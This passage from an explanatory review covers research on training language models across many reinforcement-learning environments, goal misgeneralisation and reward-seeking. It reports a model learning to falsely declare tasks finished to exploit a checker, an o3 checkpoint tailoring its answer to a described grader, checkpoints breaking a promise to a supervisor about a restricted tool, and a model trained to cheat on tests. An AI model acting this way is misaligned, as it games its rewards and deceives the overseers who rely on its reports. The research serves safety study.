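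Like the terrain ladder for walking robots, this rule relies on a designer to rank difficulty, but unlike the ladder, it never lowers the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues chose difficulty settings so that a model that can solve the harder version should also be able to solve the easier one. For instance, a model that can sort eleven numbers can also sort ten.

They first compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges of difficulty, training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With difficulties 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems, and the share with mixed results fell to zero. With much wider ranges, the model never ran out of these useful problems, but they made up a much smaller share than under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did at least as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20, even on a test that covered the same difficulties as that range.

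In a larger experiment, four models trained with adaptive difficulty on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps, the top difficulty ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. All four models did worse when trained on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment. The comparison is rather weak because 8 of the 21 fixed levels were harder than any the adaptive models had reached. A narrower fixed range might close much of the gap, as easier random terrain did in the robot experiments.

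### New kinds of problem

Zeng and colleagues tested whether variety helps beyond the training problems by keeping 50 environments out of training and drawing 50 problems from each. They trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other environments. Training on more environments consistently led to better scores on the held-out ones. The number of problems can't explain this, because a single environment can already generate as many as training needs.

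The held-out environments come from the same suite as the training ones and may share their style, so the results on outside benchmarks are more informative. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 fixed problems. They compared further training on all 400 environments with further training on the original problems, using the average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic.

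| Further training | GPU hours | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 adaptive environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
| Original fixed problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The adaptive environments gave about seven times the gain with less than a third of the computation. But this model had little left to learn from the original problems, so almost any good new material might have helped more. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adaptive difficulty from that of new kinds of problem.

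A second experiment used a model that had not yet had this kind of training. Zeng and colleagues trained it on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, with the same settings. Training on the environments produced scores about two points higher on average. Scores were higher on programming and logic, as expected since DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics, but also on two of the mathematics benchmarks. Both starting models were very small by current standards, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much a leading model would gain.

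*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found a similar benefit in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved the model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming problems did, although neither set was designed to teach mathematics.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

A sorting problem, like an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, includes all the information needed to solve it, so RLVE can improve reasoning without teaching a model to explore.

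Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of tasks that require exploration, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. Their method, PAPRIKA, usually has a model attempt each task 20 times. It pairs the best attempt with a randomly chosen worse one, then trains the model to imitate the better attempts and prefer them to the worse ones. The model doesn't make new attempts during training, so this takes less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it works only if the starting model sometimes plays well.

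Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model by 47% of its original value. To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each group. The model's success rate at identifying the best of several levers rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, but it hardly improved at Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden code from clues.

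PAPRIKA also includes a curriculum, which chooses tasks by the standard deviation of the model's score divided by its average. With rewards of 1 and 0, this would equal √((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the model's success rate. That value rises as *p* falls, so it favours tasks that the model almost never solves. Tajwar and colleagues based the score on the number of turns taken instead of success or failure. In twenty questions, their curriculum beat random selection by only 1.4 percentage points after three rounds.

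Each PAPRIKA task lasts a single episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extended training over several episodes, as RL² does. In their method, LaMer, a model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. The return credited to episode *n* includes later episodes:

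*G*<sup>(*n*)</sup> = *g*<sup>(*n*)</sup> + Σ<sub>*m*>*n*</sub> γ<sup>*m*−*n*</sup> *g*<sup>(*m*)</sup>

where *g*<sup>(*n*)</sup> is the return from episode *n* alone and γ is usually 0.6. If the model fails twice and then earns 1, the second episode gets a credit of 0.6 and the first 0.36, ignoring any discount within episodes. A failed attempt can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to a later success.

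The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method in the same experiments. Both trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same number of attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
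| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts. The lifetime objective encourages this pattern, but it makes LaMer a poor choice when a mistake on the first attempt has serious consequences. Training also took about twice as long, because the attempts at a task have to run one after another.

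The model solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles when it remembered only the records of earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it remembered only its reflections. Remembering both worked slightly less well than reflections alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short reflection gives the model clearer guidance than a full record.

LaMer also did better on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After training on four kinds of task, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the task was to find and place two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. But the unfamiliar tasks take place in the same kind of household as the training tasks and share many steps with them.

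### Testing on unseen games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used a harder test. Their method, ORBIT, trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each model played three episodes of a game with its full history in memory, and its reward was the number of episodes it won. The tests used two games absent from training: Mastermind and a maze in which the model could see only the squares next to it.

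The table gives success rates in the third episode for an 8-billion-parameter model. The ordinary version trained on the same five games but was rewarded for single episodes.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, only ORBIT helped. In the maze, ordinary training raised the score by 23 points and ORBIT by 33, so much of the improvement there didn't require training across episodes. Ordinary training also taught the model to try something different. After a failed first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 after ordinary training and 4.69 after ORBIT. ORBIT's larger advantage on Mastermind may therefore come from teaching the model to make better use of what it finds.

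In one maze, the ORBIT model failed twice, summarised both routes at the start of the third episode, and then took a new path to the goal. Unlike LaMer, ORBIT has no separate reflection step.

Larger models gained more, mainly in the later episodes. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ORBIT matched the average score of GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, across the two games. But when comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported scores for the saved version of each model that did best in the third episode of the test games, which probably makes those scores somewhat too high.

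Lin and colleagues contrast their results with PAPRIKA's success rate of about 2% on Mastermind, but the two tests are hard to compare because PAPRIKA used a different model and allowed 12 guesses in a single game, while ORBIT allowed three guesses in each of three episodes. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model is better evidence for ORBIT, but it covers only two unseen games, and the model's limited context length restricted every test to three episodes.

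### Reshaping existing environments

Writing a new environment and a reliable checker takes a lot of work. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, instead alter existing environments to target a model's weaknesses, while keeping the original checker. They use three kinds of alteration, shown here for a household task in which the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk:

- A "stage" changes the starting point. It can hide the mug in a drawer, so that the agent has to search, or clean the mug in advance to make the task easier.
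- A "contract" changes what the agent can do or see, for example by shortening the description of the room.
- A "chain" adds another task, such as heating a potato after placing the mug.

A language model chooses the alterations, except for chains, which the researchers tested separately. It reviews the agent's successes and failures, identifies a weakness, writes an alteration and tests it on the agent. If the altered task is impossible or too easy, the model revises or rejects it. Like the language model that wrote levels for Craftax, it adapts to what the agent can currently do, but it is less free to change the game and therefore less able to break the scoring.

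Huang and colleagues extracted written advice from the agent's attempts and gave it to the same model with its weights frozen. This produced the largest reported gain, 9.0 points on held-out tasks, without reinforcement learning. When they trained a different model with reinforcement learning, the results followed a different pattern. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld.

| Method | Environments | Familiar types | Held-out types |
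|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice | Original | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| Written advice | Reshaped | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 81.4% | 89.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reshaped | 87.9% | 88.8% |

With reinforcement learning, reshaping improved performance on familiar types of task but not on held-out ones. The advice transferred better, perhaps because it states general rules, such as running the relevant tests before and after changing a program.

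Targeting weaknesses also kept extra environments useful for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model solved 47.7% without advice. Advice from 300 reshaped environments raised that share to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for 300 original environments and 50.4% for 300 generated by an existing method.

### When more environments stop helping

Other experiments also suggest that the number of environments matters less than what they contain. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained models to operate a computer by imitating 3,000 demonstrations. Spreading these over 80 environments instead of 10 produced only a modest gain. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models used software tools better as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. With 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, they outperformed models trained on much larger collections.

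Training in more environments can even make agents perform worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that use both images and text, with 256 training samples from each environment. The success rate in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. In unfamiliar environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. Since the amount of data per environment stayed the same, less practice in each one can't fully explain the decline. A method that selected environments did better than training on all of them.

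Combining environments may be more useful than adding separate ones. In *CompoWorld* (2026), two models learned from 1,000 demonstrations each, drawn from the same number of environments. One model's demonstrations came from single environments and the other's from environments joined together. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, the first scored 12.83 and the second 33.33. But EnvHarness's chains of randomly joined tasks, used alone, barely changed the success rate on software problems, though they reduced the average number of steps from 55 to 42.

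### Fewer environments with better checkers

Yao and colleagues make the strongest case for the quality of environments over their number. They studied terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used a language model to review TMax, an existing collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments for training such agents. It found at least one problem in more than 60% of them, such as a checker that accepted wrong solutions or tested something the instructions hadn't asked for. The researchers also removed any environment that a stronger model, GPT-5.4, failed to solve in two attempts, which left fewer than 30% of the environments.

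Models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters improved more from reinforcement learning on these roughly 3,500 environments than on the full collection. On average, the gain was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. These percentages compare gains, not scores, so an improvement of 10 points instead of 5 would count as 100% larger. The filter removed very hard tasks as well as faulty ones, so the result combines the effects of better checkers and a more suitable level of difficulty. The figures for the full collection came from its creators' own report, which used a slightly different training setup.

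The full recipe, called RIVER, adds a penalty for repeating nearly the same command and getting nearly the same result. Of the habits the researchers examined, avoiding repetition and checking the work before finishing best predicted success. Penalising repetition improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores, but rewarding checks did not. Checking may therefore be a sign that a task is going well rather than a cause of success.

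Yao and colleagues also varied how many of eight subject areas the model trained on, then tested it on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight.

| Areas used in reinforcement learning | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% |
| 4 | 53.6% |
| 6 | 55.2% |
| 8 | 53.9% |

Training on debugging and system administration alone gave nearly four-fifths of the gain from training on all eight areas. It even raised success on data-processing tasks from 29.2% to 47.7%. Yao and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as when to inspect files or abandon a failing approach, and that the specific skills come from the model's earlier training.

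If so, variety still matters, but much of it can come before reinforcement learning. The model in this experiment had first imitated about 78,000 demonstrations from a wide range of sources. In another test, the researchers trained two copies of the model on 13,600 demonstrations each, one on a narrow set and the other on a diverse set. The copies performed about equally well at first, but the one trained on the diverse set was clearly better after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern on RLVE's problems. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model had the same reinforcement learning, but the one that started with diverse demonstrations solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts, on kinds of problem absent from the demonstrations.

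These findings are compatible with RLVE's steady gains from 1 to 256 environments. Its designers wrote every environment and checker by hand because they found that leading language models could not yet do so reliably. Each environment's difficulty also adjusted separately. The case for more environments is therefore strongest when each new one has a sound checker and a suitable difficulty. RLVE also tested reasoning on self-contained problems. A terminal agent makes a long series of decisions, and habits it learns in one subject area may carry over more easily to another.

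A faulty checker wastes training time, and the model can also learn to exploit it. In an early experiment with unfiltered environments, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. A model first trained on narrow demonstrations learned to stop early and declare the task finished. Its reward and its score on similar tasks rose during training, but its performance on outside benchmarks fell. A model first trained on diverse demonstrations improved on those benchmarks under the same rewards, perhaps because it could solve more of the tasks without exploiting the checker.

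## What goals do agents take from varied training?

The model that learned to stop early and declare its task finished had become good at something its trainers didn't want. Similarly, an agent moved to new conditions may still run, jump and find its way as well as ever but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A transfer test can detect it only if the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour in the new levels.

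### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, the platform game used in the memorisation experiments. An agent rewarded for collecting the coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training, learned to run to the right instead (Langosco and colleagues, 2022, cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

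Training on more levels of the same kind can't prevent this. If the coin is always at the end, an agent earns the same reward on every level whether its goal is to get the coin or to get to the end. Completing 98% of new CoinRun levels shows that an agent can reach the end, but not which goal it learned.

The usual remedy is to include some levels on which the two goals lead to different places, but a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and is somewhere other than the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end, and never touches a coin placed elsewhere, averages 0.99. The best CoinRun networks failed about 2% of their training levels, so the wrong goal loses less reward than their ordinary mistakes. Training discourages the wrong goal only on the one level in a hundred where the coin has moved, and only if the agent sometimes picks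 up the coin there and learns from the reward.

### Searching for the levels that matter

A teacher that looks for regret doesn't depend on how common levels with a moved coin are. On such a level, the runner earns 0 where another policy would earn 1, so its regret is 1.

| Share of levels with a moved coin | Runner's average return | Runner's worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 |
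| 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 |

A policy with close to the best average return may still have the wrong goal, as the second and third rows show, but getting close to the smallest worst-case regret rules this out if some policy can collect the coin wherever it is. This works only if the generator can move the coin. If it can't, as in the first row, the runner has no regret on any level the generator can produce, so the teacher can't find a level that exposes the wrong goal.

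In practice, the teacher has to estimate regret, and the usual estimates are least reliable on the levels that could correct the runner's goal. If the runner never collects a moved coin, these levels score much the same as impossible ones, whether the teacher uses estimated regret or learnability. PAIRED's second student can show that the levels are solvable, but only if it has learned to go for the coin itself.

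The process can start by luck. If the coin lies in the student's path on one attempt in twenty, the level has a learnability of 0.0475, which is higher than that of any level the student always solves. The teacher can then repeat the level until the student stops running past the coin.

### Goals left over from earlier tasks

The coin and the end of the level always occurred together in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied features that occur together in this way, using objects with a colour and a shape. They trained agents with PPO to reach a goal object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Every episode had a new maze, but the goal object stayed the same for three million steps. Some agents then trained for another three million steps on a second object.

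Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible first goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, making 108 agents in total. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes. The 276 pairs of objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen.

Nothing in training determined what an agent should do when it met two objects. Even so, the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

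*P*(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If object A scores one point more than object B, and B one point more than object C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90% of the other pairs, which object the agent chose more often.

The scores reveal what the agents had learned to pursue:

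- Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross was more likely to pursue crosses of other colours than other red objects. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least.
- Goals from the first stage persisted. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them.
- A feature that appeared in both stages became stronger and held back the others. An agent that moved from one cross to a cross of another colour learned to value the new colour much less than it otherwise would have.

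Because of this last effect, reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It represents an agent's goals with a few hidden variables and simulates how each stage of training would change them. It predicted the preferences well, including for types of training sequence not used to fit it.

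Varying the mazes taught the agents how to navigate, but not whether their goal was to reach something red or something cross-shaped. The results suggest that the order of tasks in a curriculum matters most when the reward changes between stages. Most of the teachers that choose mazes or terrain keep the reward the same, whereas developers of language models train them in several stages with different objectives. However, results from coloured shapes in an eight-by-eight maze may not apply to language models.

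### Strategies that work everywhere

Adding levels with moved coins works because an agent with the wrong goal then loses reward on some levels. But agents with other wrong goals may never lose reward in training. A language model could learn to guess what its grader will reward and aim for that, which succeeds whenever the guess is right. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They argue that a wider range of training tasks may not remove it, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend can behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

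In one example, a user asked a late training checkpoint (a saved version) of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Variety might even encourage this. Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, sets out the argument as a toy mathematical model. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds: the model either reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning, or it doesn't. The expected reward in one environment is then

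*E*[*R*] = *p* *s*<sub>reward</sub> + (1 − *p*) *s*<sub>local</sub>

where *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *s*<sub>reward</sub> is the average reward of those attempts, and *s*<sub>local</sub> is the average reward of the rest. Meinke calls the second skill "local" because it consists of habits that help in one environment and may not carry over to others.

Training can increase the expected reward by changing any of the three quantities. Suppose *p* is 0.01, *s*<sub>reward</sub> is 0.6 and *s*<sub>local</sub> is 0.4, so reward-seeking helps but the model rarely tries it. If training follows the slope of the formula, and we measure each quantity by its log-odds, then

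push towards reward-seeking = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*<sub>reward</sub> − *s*<sub>local</sub>) ≈ 0.002

push towards better local skill = (1 − *p*) *s*<sub>local</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>local</sub>) ≈ 0.24

Training reinforces local skill about 120 times as strongly as reward-seeking, because nearly every attempt exercises that skill. Local skill will therefore catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will then lose its advantage.

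Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 such environments at once. Any increase in its tendency to seek reward in one environment raises that tendency by half as much in each of the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. Reward-seeking in each environment then gets its own push plus half the push from each of the other 999, which multiplies the total push by about 500, to 0.99. The push on local skill is still 0.24, so reward-seeking can now take over before the local skills catch up.

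In Meinke's version, the skill of seeking reward can also transfer between environments, which further favours reward-seeking. Reward-seeking needs more environments to win if it is rarer at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. Meinke also simulated varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones, and found the same general pattern.

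### What the toy model assumes

All of this depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage, or at least improving quickly enough to gain one. Meinke assumes that the model is intelligent enough to work out what the grader rewards, that this is possible to work out, and that training doesn't penalise the extra reasoning. A commenter on the post objects that the reasoning does have a disadvantage. If seeking reward in an environment requires the local skill anyway, training may more easily improve that skill and skip the thoughts about reward.

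Meinke also acknowledges that real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into two kinds and that the effects of different environments may not simply add up. In the toy model, an agent that gets better at a task without thinking about reward gets no better at it when it does think about reward. Meinke says this is probably unrealistic, but expects that allowing such transfer would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The agent also trains on all the environments at once, with no curriculum, though Meinke's informal attempts to add one led to similar conclusions. Meinke proposes testing the ideas on small language models in which researchers can measure the skills and the transfer between environments.

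Another, more basic reply from the comments is that arithmetic also works in many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of most of the abstract reasoning that developers want a model to learn. The equations don't refer to reward as such, so if we relabel the first kind of attempt "checks its work" or "looks for evidence before acting", variety spreads that habit in the same way. Yao and colleagues' terminal agents seem to have benefited from something like this, since they improved at data processing after training only on debugging and system administration.

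The toy example would also give a different result if ordinary skill carried over between environments as easily as the inclination to seek reward. Variety would then multiply both pushes by 500, so ordinary skill would again have 120 times the push, as in a single environment. In Meinke's simulations with unequal environments, however, variety still favoured reward-seeking when reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than other skills. The disagreement therefore depends on two things nobody has measured in a large model: how much reward a model gains by thinking about its grader once it has good general skills, and whether reward-seeking or those skills transfer better.

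### Keeping track of what spreads

Meinke and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits, meaning any tendencies, desirable or not, more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

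Holding total computation equal matters because adding environments then leaves fewer attempts for each. If 100,000 attempts are spread over 10 environments, a model gets 10,000 attempts to learn the peculiarities of each, but if they are spread over 1,000 environments, it gets only 100. A strategy that works in all of them can still get practice from all 100,000 attempts. Variety therefore helps the general strategy and leaves less time for strategies specific to particular environments to develop.

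Apollo Research reports that experiments with several training methods and models confirmed the framework's description of how traits change. Those results do not show that variety made a leading model seek reward, because that also depends on how much reward-seeking increases reward in the environments its developers use.

A separate framework shows what this kind of accounting involves. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in a response, and ω the factor by which one training update changes that response's probability. If *s* depends only on the prompt and the response, the average level of the trait, *T*, changes by

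Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

the covariance of the two. For example, suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user. If an update multiplies the probability of these responses by 1.1 on average and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of flattering responses rises from 50% to 55%. It makes no difference whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that merely tended to accompany it.

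Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model was right. The suggestion was correct 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers, and their equation closely matched the changes in this influence over 100 updates.

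Following the suggestion can earn reward even though it isn't the intended goal, just like reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any update. A developer can use it to see that a trait is spreading, but not to tell whether the varied training, the grader or the starting model is responsible.

### Measurements on o3 and Olmo 3

The most direct evidence of reward-seeking in a large model comes from the o3 experiments, in which Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as though a particular claim about what the grader rewards were true. Stating the claim in a prompt might not have worked, because the model could disbelieve it or recognise a test.

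A single claim would not be enough either. If documents say that graders like one style of code and the model adopts it, the model may have concluded that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on opposite claims. One copy read that the grader rewards feature *f* and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

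grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the grader rewards its opposite

If the model follows the grader, the gap is positive. If it follows the other authority, the gap is negative.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap grew far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

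They then applied it to checkpoints from a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
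|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming tests with three neutral features of coding style, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities. The late checkpoint had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

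In the promise test, both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. The gap between the two sets is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. The results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

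Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because keeping track of the grader scores well in many environments. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. They compared earlier and later checkpoints from one run, and the later checkpoints had more training of every kind. They may also have been more capable and better at recognising when they were being graded. Separating these causes would require runs of equal length with different numbers of environments.

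vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and did not replicate the effect found in o3. This was a small project on one model, done during an AI safety course, but it is evidence that such training doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the contrast to identify the cause, and the comparison of Olmo 3 before and after training doesn't vary the number of environments.
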